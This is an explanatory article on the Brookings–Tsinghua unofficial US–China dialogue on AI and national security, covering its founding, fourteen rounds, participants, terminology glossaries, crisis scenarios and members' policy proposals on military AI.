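# Who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security

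## How the dialogue began and how its teams are organized

The US–China dialogue on AI and national security is a series of unofficial meetings in which American and Chinese experts discuss military uses of artificial intelligence and the dangers they might create. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, hosts the American team through its Foreign Policy program. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing hosts the Chinese team. The two teams first met in October 2019 and had completed 14 rounds by February 2026. They have discussed which AI weapons to place off limits, how closely humans should supervise the rest, how an accident could escalate and, more recently, how people might lose control of an advanced AI system.

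### Track I and Track II

Diplomats use "Track I" for official talks between governments and "Track II" for talks between people who hold no government office or do not speak for a government. In the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center, defined Track II more narrowly as dialogues between former officials and experts without a government affiliation. That definition is a little too narrow for the dialogue he helps to run, because at least two participants worked for state institutions. Zhu Qichao, whom CISS (2022) named as the Chinese project lead, came from the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Jackie Kerr, who co-moderated a session that CISS (2024) described, came from the US military's National Defense University. Neither appears in the record as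 a government spokesperson.

Officials in a Track I meeting can lodge complaints and make commitments. The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Yang Tao of the Chinese foreign ministry, Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council co-chaired the talks, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reported that the US envoys raised China's misuse of AI, while China said its envoys had rebuked the US over restrictions on Chinese AI.

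Members of the Brookings and CISS teams cannot make binding commitments. David Edelman, an MIT researcher on the American team, argued in the Brookings podcast that this is useful because experts can explore where the two countries' policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability" about the result. In his experience, officials also lack the time for hundred-hour dialogues. But he conceded that an unofficial (Track II) dialogue can never have better access than an official (Track I) one.

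The dialogue is unofficial but not fully separate from government. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, wrote that the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. They did not identify the observers or the departments. Theirs is an insider account, since Xiao Qian is a deputy director of CISS and Zhu Rongsheng is a nonresident fellow there.

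The known funders are private. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* credits the Berggruen Institute, a think tank founded by the investor Nicolas Berggruen, and the Minderoo Foundation, the philanthropy of the Australian mining businessman Andrew Forrest. CISS (2023) also listed Minderoo as a co-host of the eighth round, in Milan. Forrest gave opening remarks at a public event on the dialogue in January 2025, where he urged his own slogan for military AI, "no harm to citizens". That goes well beyond anything the two teams have announced that they agree on.

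### Two accounts of the founding

At that January 2025 event, one founder from each side explained how the talks began. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) records the event in an automated transcript.

Chris Meserole, who worked at Brookings when the dialogue started, described the mood of "2018 or so". AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human Go players, had recently shown how fast AI was improving, and people in Washington and Beijing were talking of an arms race. Meserole said such races can go wrong when one state invests heavily in a new military technology, its rival does the same in response, and the buildup ends in a conflict that neither wanted. The two governments had little trust in each other and few channels for talking about AI, so each could easily misread the other. Meserole also said that norms against nuclear proliferation first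 took shape between two powers and then spread, which was a reason to begin with two countries.

He also described a danger that he considered specific to AI. If each side believes that the other does not understand how AI systems fail, each has an incentive to cut corners on safety and rush out its own systems. The teams therefore exchanged memos before the early rounds, explaining how each understood AI's failure modes. Meserole thought the memos were among the most useful things the dialogue produced, because they made it harder to argue that the other side did not understand the technology.

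In July 2019, Tsinghua held a special session on AI at its World Peace Forum, an annual security conference in Beijing. Xiao Qian recalled that Brookings afterwards approached Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, and asked whether the two institutions could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round followed that October.

These accounts are broadly compatible. Meserole explained the motive, while Xiao described the occasion and said the Americans asked first. Xiao and Zhu divide the credit more evenly, naming Fu Ying and John Allen, the retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, as joint initiators. They also date CISS's work on AI and security to 2018, so the center was already interested in the subject when the Americans approached it. At the Brookings event, Forrest gave a third account, tracing the dialogue to a conversation he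 had in the late 2010s with "a very senior leader", whom he did not name. Neither Meserole nor Xiao mentioned that conversation.

### The fourteen rounds

The chronology below relies mainly on notices that CISS has posted for most rounds. Besides Fu Ying, Allen, Xiao and Meserole, the leading figures are Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy; Da Wei, the director of CISS; and Chen Qi, another CISS deputy director.

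| Round | Date | Place | Leading figures (Chinese; American) | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 October 2019 | Beijing | Not given | Not given |
| 2 | 14 February 2020 | Munich, partly by video | Fu Ying; John Allen | Not given |
| 3 | 26–27 October 2020 | Online | Fu Ying; John Allen | Not given |
| 4 | 20 April 2021 | Online | Not given | Not given |
| 5 | 30 October 2021 | Online | Fu Ying; John Allen | Over 20 |
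| 6 | 7 April 2022 | Online | Fu Ying; John Allen | Over 30 |
| 7 | Between April 2022 and August 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 8 | 29 September 2023 | Milan | Zhu Qichao; Colin Kahl, Chris Meserole | Over 30, with guests |
| 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich | Not given | Not given |
| 10 | 16–17 June 2024 | Bali | Chen Qi; Colin Kahl | Over 30 |
| 11 | 7 October 2024 | Venice | Xiao Qian; Colin Kahl | Over 30 |
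| 12 | 13–14 February 2025 | Munich | Not given | Not given |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai | Da Wei; Colin Kahl | Over 30 |
| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich | Not given | Over 40 |

CISS (2020) dated the third round to 26–27 October in a notice from that same week, but a year later, in its notice of the fifth round, CISS gave the date as 31 October. The earlier notice is more likely to be right. There is almost no record of the seventh round. It came after the sixth, and CISS already counted seven rounds when it reported on a working-group meeting held in August 2023.

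Xiao and Zhu wrote that the teams kept up two dialogues a year even at the lowest point in U.S.–China relations. The dates roughly match this, except that only three rounds took place in 2022 and 2023 combined. Apart from the first, all the in-person rounds with a known location took place in third countries. The Munich rounds were in February, around the time of the Munich Security Conference, which many officials and experts attend anyway.

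Attendance grew from more than 20 people in October 2021 to more than 40 in Munich (CISS, 2026). In June 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) still gave the total as 14 rounds, and no notice of a fifteenth has surfaced. The government talks on AI that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*) are a separate Track I channel.

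### Who does what

Each side has a head of delegation, who leads its team and speaks for it at the opening. Fu Ying and Allen held these roles in the early rounds. Kahl had replaced Allen by the Milan meeting in September 2023, and Xu (2025) described him as head of the US delegation. It is less clear who succeeded Fu Ying, whose name does not appear in CISS's notices of the later rounds. The people from the center who appear opposite Kahl are Chen Qi in Bali, Xiao Qian in Venice and, as CISS (2025) reported, Da Wei in Dubai.

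Below the heads of delegation, each side has had a project lead, who runs its research and moderates sessions. Hass was the American lead in 2021 and 2022. On the Chinese side, Li Bin, a Tsinghua professor of international relations, led the team of scholars in 2020, and Zhu Qichao was project lead by October 2021.

Other members take turns moderating sessions, and these assignments are often the only public evidence that a particular person attended. CISS reported that in Bali, Kerr and Dong Ting of CISS chaired the discussion of terms, Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, chaired one on the official US–China talks, and Hass chaired one on the project's next phase. Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic, who had moderated a session in Milan, gave talks in two sessions. CISS (2024) noted that Melanie Sisson of Brookings moderated the Venice session on the risks of advanced AI.

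Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said at the Brookings event that the teams began with simple hypothetical cases to get people away from prepared remarks. Later, when they met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and worked through a crisis caused by an AI error. Schneider wrote the cases so that players could not tell which country had made the mistake. The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios, and she found the differences informative because each side chose the dangers that worried it most.

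### Two glossaries in place of one

The terminology working group is the clearest example of how the teams divide their work. The teams set it up at the seventh round, and it first met by video in August 2023. *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), an interim report from CISS, records 64 terms proposed by the Chinese experts and 42 by the Americans, with 25 "achieving joint interpretation".

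That last phrase overstates what the group produced. When the group met for the second time, in September 2023, CISS (2023) described the 25 terms as "overlapping entries" whose interpretation the experts were still discussing. At that point the group planned to write a joint glossary. Xiao Qian has cited as encouragement the glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognized nuclear powers published together in 2022, after ten years of work. The group instead produced two glossaries, in which each team defined the terms for its own side, drawing on its government's documents where it could. Dong Ting, who joined the group that September, argued at the Brookings event that the purpose was less to agree on the definitions than to learn why they differ.

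Brookings (2024) published the first American glossary on 30 August 2024. The two sides put forward 20 terms about AI risk for the twelfth round, and after it each side defined nine of them. The American definitions appeared in March 2025, and the Chinese definitions a week later in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added one more term in January 2026.

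The entries for "meaningful human control" show what a reader gains from having both. The American entry, which comes from a primer by the scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, sets three conditions:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure the action is lawful.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and trainers have prepared its operators, so that control is effective.

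The Chinese entry, in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), first cautions that this is a scholars' concept, not an official military term. It then calls for humans to confirm the weapon's action at critical points, such as when verifying the target and just before the strike, so that the decision never rests on sensors or software alone.

The American text mainly emphasizes what the operator knows and preparation beforehand, while the Chinese text emphasizes checkpoints during the mission. If a well-informed operator launches a well-tested weapon that later strikes without further approval, that might satisfy the American conditions but would break the Chinese one. An operator who approves every strike on a screen while knowing almost nothing about the targets would have the reverse problem. Two delegations could therefore both endorse "meaningful human control"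 but have different weapons in mind.

### What is public about the membership

The CISS interim report of April 2024 ends by listing 17 team members and mentioning "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich* (Huang, 2020), published the day after the second round, named Li Bin and six other Chinese scholars. Only three of those seven are on the 2024 list. Zhu Qichao is on neither list, although he helped to close the Milan round barely six months before the 2024 list came out. He may have left the team or preferred not to be identified.

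Xiao Qian described a pool of nearly 30 experts on the Chinese side and seemed to put the American pool at more than 20, though the transcript is rough at this point. Many of the Chinese experts contribute without coming to every meeting, so even a complete list would not show who attended a given round.

No comparable American list has been found. The acknowledgements in the Brookings glossary list the coordinator, three editors and the web designer by name, but mention "the U.S. experts" only as a group. Public events and the Chinese host's notices together identify nine Americans: Allen, Hass, Kahl, Meserole, Sellitto, Kerr, Edelman, Schneider and Sisson. If Xiao's figure is right, that is less than half of the pool. These sources are also more likely to name people who chaired or spoke than those who only took part.

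Meserole said the teams agreed at the outset to keep a low profile because privacy took pressure off the conversation and helped build trust. The agreement can't have kept the dialogue itself secret for long, since CISS was publishing notices and names by February 2020. Track II dialogues also don't have to conceal who takes part. The National Committee on United States–China Relations runs one on the digital economy that also covers AI, and its consensus agreement, NCUSCR (2025), lists the delegation members from both countries. Military AI is a more sensitive subject, and members who work for defense institutions may have more to lose from publicity. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how many of the Americans, or of the unnamed Chinese members, have worked for the governments whose policies they discuss.

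## The American participants

At least five of the nine Americans whose names are public had served in the US government or military before joining the dialogue. John Allen was a Marine general, Colin Kahl a senior Pentagon official, Ryan Hass a diplomat and David Edelman a White House adviser. Jacquelyn Schneider was an Air Force officer before she became a scholar. Both known heads of delegation had held defense posts, but scholars designed much of what the teams did at meetings.

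### John Allen

Allen commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan from 2011 to 2013 and became president of Brookings in 2017. CISS's notices show him speaking for the American side until April 2022.

For the first three rounds the teams kept their findings confidential. In December 2020 Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, reported on them in a pair of essays, one by each chair. Allen's essay listed four subjects of discussion:

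- Whether AI weapons need extra limits on what they may attack, and whether some places should be "AI-free zones".
- How proportionality and human oversight could keep a conflict from escalating by accident.
- Which data militaries should not use to train weapons, and whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's training data. Such an attack could make a system mistake civilian targets for military ones.
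- What part the US and China should play in building international norms.

Both teams affirmed that AI weapons should comply with international law, especially the principles of distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality (avoiding civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain). That would mean training both developers and operators and holding them responsible. The teams also affirmed that the weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and that the two sides should keep talking.

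This was a modest result. The first affirmation mostly restates existing law, and the third is only a commitment to hold more meetings. The second depends on the word "appropriate", which the Pentagon also uses. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) quotes a directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so an American could accept the second affirmation without asking the Pentagon to change anything. Allen reported no agreement on off-limits targets or data. He also cautioned that the affirmations were the experts' views and not necessarily those of their governments.

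The list of shared understandings that Hass and Kahl published with Brookings in April 2024 includes human control over nuclear weapons, but the three affirmations do not. Either the teams reached that understanding after Allen wrote, or they did not yet want to announce it.

Allen made a better case for acting early. Governments began to debate cybersecurity seriously only after the world had built its networks and attackers had exploited them. In 2020 most AI weapons were still immature and not yet widely deployed. Allen argued that militaries will be less willing to accept limits on a weapon once they have paid for it and built their plans around it.

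Allen's own role ended in June 2022. Michigan Public (2022) carried an Associated Press report that the FBI had seized his electronic data. Authorities said he had made false statements and withheld "incriminating" documents about his role in an illegal lobbying campaign for Qatar. Richard Olson, a former US ambassador, had already pleaded guilty to federal charges in the same investigation. Brookings put Allen on leave, and he resigned on 12 June. The Media Line's *Amid Probe Into Alleged Lobbying for Qatar, US General Resigns* quoted his letter, which called the decision "best for all concerned in this moment".

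The Justice Department closed its investigation of Allen at the end of January 2023 without charging him. His lawyer announced this and an unnamed law enforcement official confirmed it to the Associated Press, but the department declined to comment. In a CNN report on ABC17 News, the lawyer said Allen would face no charges over a June 2017 trip to Qatar under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who lobby for foreign governments to register, or under any other law.

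That trip took place more than two years before the first round, and the allegations concerned Qatar, not China or AI. Qatar was a major funder of Brookings, according to Responsible Statecraft's *DOJ drops probe into former Brookings president's lobbying* (2023), but it is not one of the dialogue's known funders. Because of the allegations, the American team lost its leader nine weeks after the sixth round.

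### Colin Kahl

It is unclear who led the team next, including at the seventh round, which left almost no public record. Kahl could not have led an unofficial delegation for most of that time, because he was under secretary of defense for policy from April 2021 to July 2023. He first appears in CISS's notice of the September 2023 round in Milan. In January 2025 he told a Brookings audience that he had been head of delegation "for the past couple of years". He was still in office two years before that, so he probably took over in the summer or early autumn of 2023 and was rounding up. Hass and Meserole were both available to lead the team before then, but there is no evidence that either did.

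CISS mistakenly called Kahl a former deputy secretary of defense in its notice of the November 2025 Dubai round. The deputy secretary is the department's second-ranking official, one level above Kahl's old post. CISS gave his title correctly in its earlier notices.

Kahl is also a professor at Stanford, where he runs a program on geopolitics, technology and governance. The notices record little of what he contributed at the meetings beyond opening and closing speeches. His views are clearer from his writing, above all his reply to an article by his colleague Melanie Sisson, discussed below.

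### Ryan Hass

Hass has been a visible member of the team under both heads of delegation. His CV, Brookings' *Ryan Hass* (2025), lists him as a political officer at the US embassy in Beijing from 2009 to 2012 and the National Security Council's director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia from 2013 to 2017. At the council he advised President Obama and coordinated China policy across government departments. He also joined Obama's state-visit delegations in Beijing in 2014 and Washington in 2015, according to AmCham Hong Kong's *Ryan Hass*. He moved to Brookings in 2017 and has directed its China center since July 2023.

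As project lead, Hass moderated the fifth round's session on definitions and, as CISS reported, a session in the sixth on how to test AI systems before anyone uses them. Under Kahl, he chaired the planning sessions in Bali and Venice. He also moderated the public event of January 2025, although the automated transcript credits two of his remarks to Kahl. In one, the speaker points out that the dialogue began during the first Trump administration, before AI was fashionable. The next panelist replies "Thank you, Ryan", so the speaker was almost certainly Hass.

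Hass's April 2024 article with Kahl offered advice for the official talks about to open in Geneva. They wanted the two governments to discuss how to prevent accidental escalation, and then dangers to both countries, such as AI-assisted attacks on hospitals and power grids or the release of dangerous pathogens. They also raised deepfake videos that interfere in elections. Two years later, in the Brookings podcast, Hass called the Geneva talks "shambolic". He said the two sides had not prepared properly and had arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they might achieve. He was criticizing an administration in which Kahl had served. Hass wanted diplomats to settle the agenda before the next official talks, and he warned against expecting steady progress. In his experience of the unofficial dialogue, some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and then productivity would jump.

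### Chris Meserole and the failure memos

Meserole came from research, as director of Brookings' Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative, a post he still held when he helped to close the Milan round. He then became executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced AI. He seems to have stayed in the dialogue after the move, since he said in January 2025 that he had taken part in 11 conversations, the number of rounds held by then. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic was also on the team, so the American side had at least two members whose employers build advanced AI or represent the companies that do. They brought technical knowledge, but also a commercial stake in how governments regulate AI.

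Meserole's best-known contribution is the exchange of memos on how AI systems fail, which he credited with weakening the case for rushing military AI into service. He thought these memos had more impact than those the teams wrote on other topics.

Neither side appears to have published the memos, but the December 2020 essays suggest what they may have covered. Allen wrote that machine-learning systems often fail in unexpected ways, and that their speed could make a conflict escalate quickly. In the companion essay, Fu Ying warned of contaminated training data.

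Meserole's claim about the memos' effect is plausible, but he gave no example of a program that either military delayed. The memos also showed what scholars understood, which is weak evidence of what the officers and contractors who build the weapons understand. Even if a government understands a danger, it can still decide to take the risk.

He gave some of the credit to dinners and side conversations in Beijing and Munich, where the teams had met before the pandemic forced them online. He thought the relationships built there had helped the teams keep working together over video.

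### Jacquelyn Schneider's scenarios

Schneider studies how technology and political psychology affect security. Her scenarios gave the teams specific cases to argue about. One of the first combined AI with the use of nuclear weapons, and she recalled wondering whether the group was ready for it and finding that it was. Later scenarios covered accidents with conventional AI weapons, disinformation and whole military campaigns.

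CISS's notices show how the method developed. In October 2021 the teams discussed five short cases of escalation involving autonomy and AI. CISS did not say who wrote the cases. The cases in Milan included swarms of different kinds of drone. In Bali, Schneider ran a simulation in which the experts split into groups, looked for the risks in different uses of AI and worked out how to stop a crisis from escalating.

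She hid which country was at fault because she wanted players to look for dangers that neither side would want, and players who didn't know whose system had failed couldn't side with their own country. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar on the Chinese team, said that nobody in the games wanted events to get out of control and that almost everyone kept stressing the need for a human in the loop.

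The same design leaves out one of the hardest parts of a real crisis, which is working out who fired and whether they meant to. If an AI-guided missile hit an American or Chinese ship, that ship's government would ask this first. Players who know from the start that the strike was an accident don't have to answer that question, and they may find it easier to cooperate than officials would. Schneider called her account of what games can do "pretty optimistic", and said that the games had also exposed disagreements and misperceptions between the teams.

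The panel at the Brookings event disagreed about whether current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities. Schneider thought the more important question was when leaders would believe that a system was good enough to make strategic decisions, because they would act on that belief whether or not it was right.

### David Edelman

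Edelman worked in the Obama White House, first on international cyber policy at the National Security Council and later as a special assistant to the president for economic and technology policy. He spent years with a UN group of governmental experts on cybersecurity. He now directs a project on technology, the economy and national security at MIT and is a nonresident fellow at Brookings.

CISS reported that Edelman and Xiao Qian gave the keynote talks in Bali on the project's next phase. The two shared a stage again at a UN conference on AI and security in Geneva, shortly before the podcast of July 2026. Edelman said on the podcast that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust, which the governments lack. His description is more cautious than Meserole's, who spoke of a "high trust environment", but the two are compatible if Meserole meant the people in the room and Edelman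 meant their governments.

Edelman thought the two countries' most obvious common interest was keeping AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. He said he had heard worries about biological risks from Chinese contacts, among others. He doubted that a single international agency for AI, modeled on the one for nuclear energy, could keep up with the technology. He also noted that intergovernmental bodies generally leave out the private companies and universities that develop AI.

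### Melanie Sisson's model of a crisis

In 2025, Brookings published an exchange that is the fullest public record of the two teams reasoning with each other. Sisson, a fellow at Brookings' center for security, strategy and technology, wrote the opening article, and Kahl, Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian replied. CISS posted Xiao (2025), *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, on 18 November, two days after the Dubai round ended.

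Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divided an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. Suppose a solar storm distorts the signals that guide an AI-run patrol boat (the initiation). The boat rams a foreign coast guard vessel (the action), and several sailors drown (the effect). Their government cannot tell from the collision whether a storm or an admiral caused it, and sends AI-guided boats of its own (the response). Any of those boats could also fail and begin the cycle again.

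In Sisson's scheme, a crisis can start with a technical failure or with a government's use of a system. She listed three kinds of failure: an error that engineers can identify, one that they cannot, and a distorted signal like the one in the example. Governments can disrupt or destroy something, either on purpose or through an accidental or unauthorized act. The American glossary's entry for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" uses almost the same division, which suggests that the scheme and the team's shared definitions developed together.

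Sisson then asked how two rival governments might decide what to regulate first, since they cannot regulate everything at once. They could rank dangers by risk (probability multiplied by seriousness), but no accepted method exists for estimating the probabilities. They could count the foreseeable scenarios in which each kind of system causes a crisis, but they would miss the unforeseeable ones. Or they could start with the systems closest to deployment, but this requires predictions that soon go out of date. She saw no reason to think any of these methods would work better than the others.

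Kahl's reply was more practical. He first explained why arms control for AI is so hard. Inspectors would struggle to tell military AI software from civilian software, and they would also struggle to tell a drone that runs AI from one that does not. Looking closely enough to be sure might expose military secrets. He therefore proposed eight steps that the two countries might take without waiting for a verifiable treaty:

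- Draw up a joint classification of AI failures and incidents.
- Agree on definitions of the dangerous actions in Sisson's scheme.
- Exchange testing principles and documentation, but not code.
- Notify each other of peacetime exercises with AI systems, and share the safety lessons afterwards.
- Set standard procedures for communicating when a system does something unintended.
- Protect official channels from AI-generated fakes, with a promise not to simulate each other's messages and an agreed way to verify them.
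- Require human approval for any use of weapons when their forces meet in peacetime, as when aircraft intercept each other.
- Promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and communications. This would supplement the Lima statement, in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The list is useful because officials could take up any item separately. But by Kahl's own argument, the two strongest pledges are the hardest to check. An American pilot cannot see whether a human approved a Chinese drone's next move, and a state that finds an intruder in its nuclear network may not be able to tell whether AI helped. Each side could more easily tell whether the other had announced an exercise or answered a call.

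Sun welcomed the model and wanted more detail. He suggested logging every decision that departs sharply from what a system's operators expected, so that engineers could separate faults in the model from outside causes. He would keep humans closely involved in nuclear command and in identifying targets for lethal strikes, while gradually letting some surveillance and logistics systems run without them. He warned that in many systems the human nominally in control does little more than approve what the machine proposes. On Sisson's ranking problem, he favored starting with mature systems while watching for immature ones that might advance suddenly. Kahl proposed notice of exercises, while Sun suggested that states announce deployments of military AI in advance and report on operations afterwards.

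Xiao spent more of her reply on politics. She described the rivalry as a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. From China's perspective, she said, US export controls and investment restrictions are attempts to contain its AI development. She also treated Sisson's remark about probabilities as a sign of this dilemma. That seems a stretch, because better relations would not by themselves supply the missing data. Sun explained more directly that there have been too few real-world failures of military AI to calculate probabilities from.

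Both Chinese authors called for "red lines" but meant different things. Sun wanted the two countries to agree on which military uses of AI are strictly off limits. Xiao wanted each country to define the sensitive areas where it cannot cooperate, and to stop expanding them, so that the two could cooperate in other areas. An American official who accepted "red lines" in principle would need to ask which kind was being proposed.

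Sisson conceded in her closing comment that the model left out technical detail and the political setting. She had kept it simple on purpose because she found most discussion of military AI either too technical for decision-makers or too abstract to act on. She hoped the model would help people in both countries prepare for a time when relations were less rigid. The teams were already working on the problem she had raised. According to CISS, the Dubai round focused on a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers.

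## The Chinese participants

Fu Ying, the first known leader of the Chinese team, held public office while she led it, whereas Allen and Kahl had both left government before they led the American team. Most of those who later spoke for the Chinese side worked at Tsinghua, as did seven of the 17 team members whom CISS named in 2024. But the team has also included people from state think tanks and military universities, so it is harder to say which of its members were independent of the state.

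### Fu Ying

Fu joined China's foreign ministry in 1978. According to her biography from NCUSCR, she became ambassador to the Philippines in 1998, then served in Australia from 2004 to 2007 and in the United Kingdom from 2007 to 2009. She was a vice foreign minister until 2013, first for European affairs and then for Asia. She moved to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, where she chaired the foreign affairs committee and acted as the legislature's spokesperson until 2018. From 2018 to 2023 she was the committee's vice chair. She is the founding chair of CISS.

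Fu was vice chair during every round she is known to have led. Zheng reported in *China-US relations* that Fu and Allen led all of the first three rounds, including the Beijing round, for which CISS named no leaders. The biographical note under the essays that Fu and Allen published in December 2020 gives her CISS post and her former job as vice minister but leaves out her role in the legislature. An American reader would have taken her for a retired diplomat running a think tank.

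In her essay, Fu rejected a total ban on weapons that find and kill people without human approval. She thought that countries would struggle to agree on one, that talks would drag on, and that the militarization of AI was "all but inevitable". She argued that it would be more practical to make AI weapons comply with existing international law. But even if armies are certain to use AI, they might still give up one kind of AI weapon. Militaries use lasers widely, yet in 1995 states agreed to ban those designed to blind people permanently. Fu's objection about slow talks is stronger, because a treaty that takes years to negotiate does nothing about weapons deployed in the meantime.

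She described three dangers:

- AI has technical defects that could stop an attacker from confining a strike to its target. The extra damage could then escalate the conflict.
- Bad data could mislead commanders. If another country contaminated a training dataset, for example, the system might produce false reconnaissance and prompt a needless deployment.
- People and machines may work together badly, because machines lack intuition, common sense and a sense of responsibility. She called this the "ultimate challenge".

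Some of Fu's remedies were specific, such as having militaries lawfully collect enough training data and label it accurately, and having countries set a threshold for human involvement. Her proposal that countries prohibit decision aids that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk" was much too broad. She said machines cannot reflect human responsibility, so a strict reading would prohibit every AI system that advises a commander. Allen reported no agreement on such a ban in his half of the publication.

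The Chinese team also proposed grading weapons by autonomy, perhaps in five levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. Fu hoped this would clarify what humans must do at each level, but she did not define the levels or say which ones should be off limits. Suppose one drone picks a target and waits for approval, while another strikes unless its operator objects within ten seconds. Their operators have very different amounts of control, but the names alone do not show which level each drone belongs to.

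Fu also wrote that "China is ready to work with the U.S." on governing AI. Unlike Allen, she did not add that the experts' views might differ from their governments'. She spoke similarly when she opened the fifth round in October 2021, saying, according to CISS, that China had always promoted the healthy development of AI. She may have been used to speaking for her country after a career as an ambassador and a spokesperson, rather than acting on instructions.

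In a later account of the project, *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, Fu said it was working on norms such as a ban on using AI weapons against nuclear power plants and large dams. This ban is more specific than anything in the 2020 essays, but she did not say that the teams had agreed on it. She praised China's approach to AI as responsible and blamed the United States for the lack of official cooperation, and she did not criticize any Chinese policy.

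Fu Ying was more pessimistic in Paris in February 2025, at an event held alongside an international AI summit. Zhao of the *South China Morning Post* quoted her as saying that "many are not optimistic about US-China AI collaboration". She still thought the two countries could always find a way to control the machine if they worked together. CISS's summary, *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), emphasized her call to keep geopolitics out of AI safety and did not mention her pessimism in its opening lines.

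There is little public record of her activities in 2026. A May newsletter article, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, reports that she urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. The dialogue also held its fourteenth round in Munich that month, but CISS did not name the round's leading figures, so it is unclear whether she took part.

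### Xiao Qian

Xiao has been in the dialogue since the first round and has written about it in English more often than any other Chinese member. She is a deputy director of CISS. The byline of *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), the Chinese version of an article she wrote for *Foreign Policy*, also lists her as vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. She has no documented government career.

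In January 2025 she told Brookings' audience that the dialogue had met its original aims of opening a channel and building trust among the experts. But she admitted progress had been limited and said new American sanctions made meetings harder to hold. Three months later, in an article quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), she called for the two countries to rebuild trust so that they could "address the existential risks of AI".

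Xiao made her most detailed proposals in September 2026, after the two presidents had agreed to start official AI talks. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) sorts the possible agenda into three parts, following the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

Xiao thought that preventing misuse by terrorists and criminals offered the best chance of early cooperation. The governments could agree on which kinds of critical infrastructure to protect from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and draw up voluntary lists of attacks that neither would accept. The second part would deal with malfunctions in advanced AI. A joint technical group could compare methods of testing and reporting incidents. The third part covered effects on society, such as harm to children and lost jobs. Xiao considered these issues the least politically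 sensitive, and they are also the furthest from the military questions that the Brookings and CISS teams first met to discuss.

Xiao worried most that one government might mistake the other's technical failure for an attack and retaliate before it had time to check. She therefore wanted each side to name emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could grow into a fuller crisis channel. Governments could adopt this modest proposal without agreeing on what counts as safe AI, but it would still depend on officials answering the call and believing what they hear.

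She also described an "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and safety researchers know the most about the risks of advanced AI, but only governments can make policy or manage a national crisis. An unofficial dialogue can bring technical knowledge to officials if the right experts attend. Xiao warned that some might stay away for fear that taking part would make later travel harder or cause trouble for their employers.

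Xiao was more willing than Fu to criticize Beijing. In an essay for the June 2026 collection she wrote with colleagues, she asked only Washington to change its mindset. By September she was also saying that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the official talks, which let the United States shape much of the discussion. She was criticizing Beijing's tactics, not its AI policy, but Fu's essays contain no similar criticism.

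### Da Wei

Da Wei, the director of CISS, spoke opposite Kahl at the Dubai round in November 2025. CISS did not call Da head of delegation or report what he said. The experts in Dubai worked through two scenarios, one about threats from non-state actors and the other about AI systems that behave inconsistently, and also discussed AI and nuclear weapons.

CISS's notices of the dialogue do not describe his earlier career. Their headlines show that he was a visiting scholar at Stanford, where Kahl teaches, around April 2024, and that he went to the United States in early 2026 for a separate "senior-level" unofficial dialogue. Like Fu, he is not on the list of team members that CISS published in 2024, which therefore omits some of the most senior people involved.

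### Who was on the 2024 list

The interim report from CISS names 17 people. The table groups them by their main affiliation in April 2024.

| Main affiliation | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| CISS staff | 6 | Xiao Qian, Chen Qi, Sun Chenghao, Dong Ting, Zheng Lefeng, Zhang Ding |
| Retired PLA officers | 2 | Xu Weidi, Zhang Ling |
| State think tanks | 2 | Liu Chong, Lu Chuanying |
| University scholars of international relations | 2 | Wu Riqiang, Qi Haotian |
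| University lawyer | 1 | Li Qiang |
| University engineer | 1 | Liu Wei |
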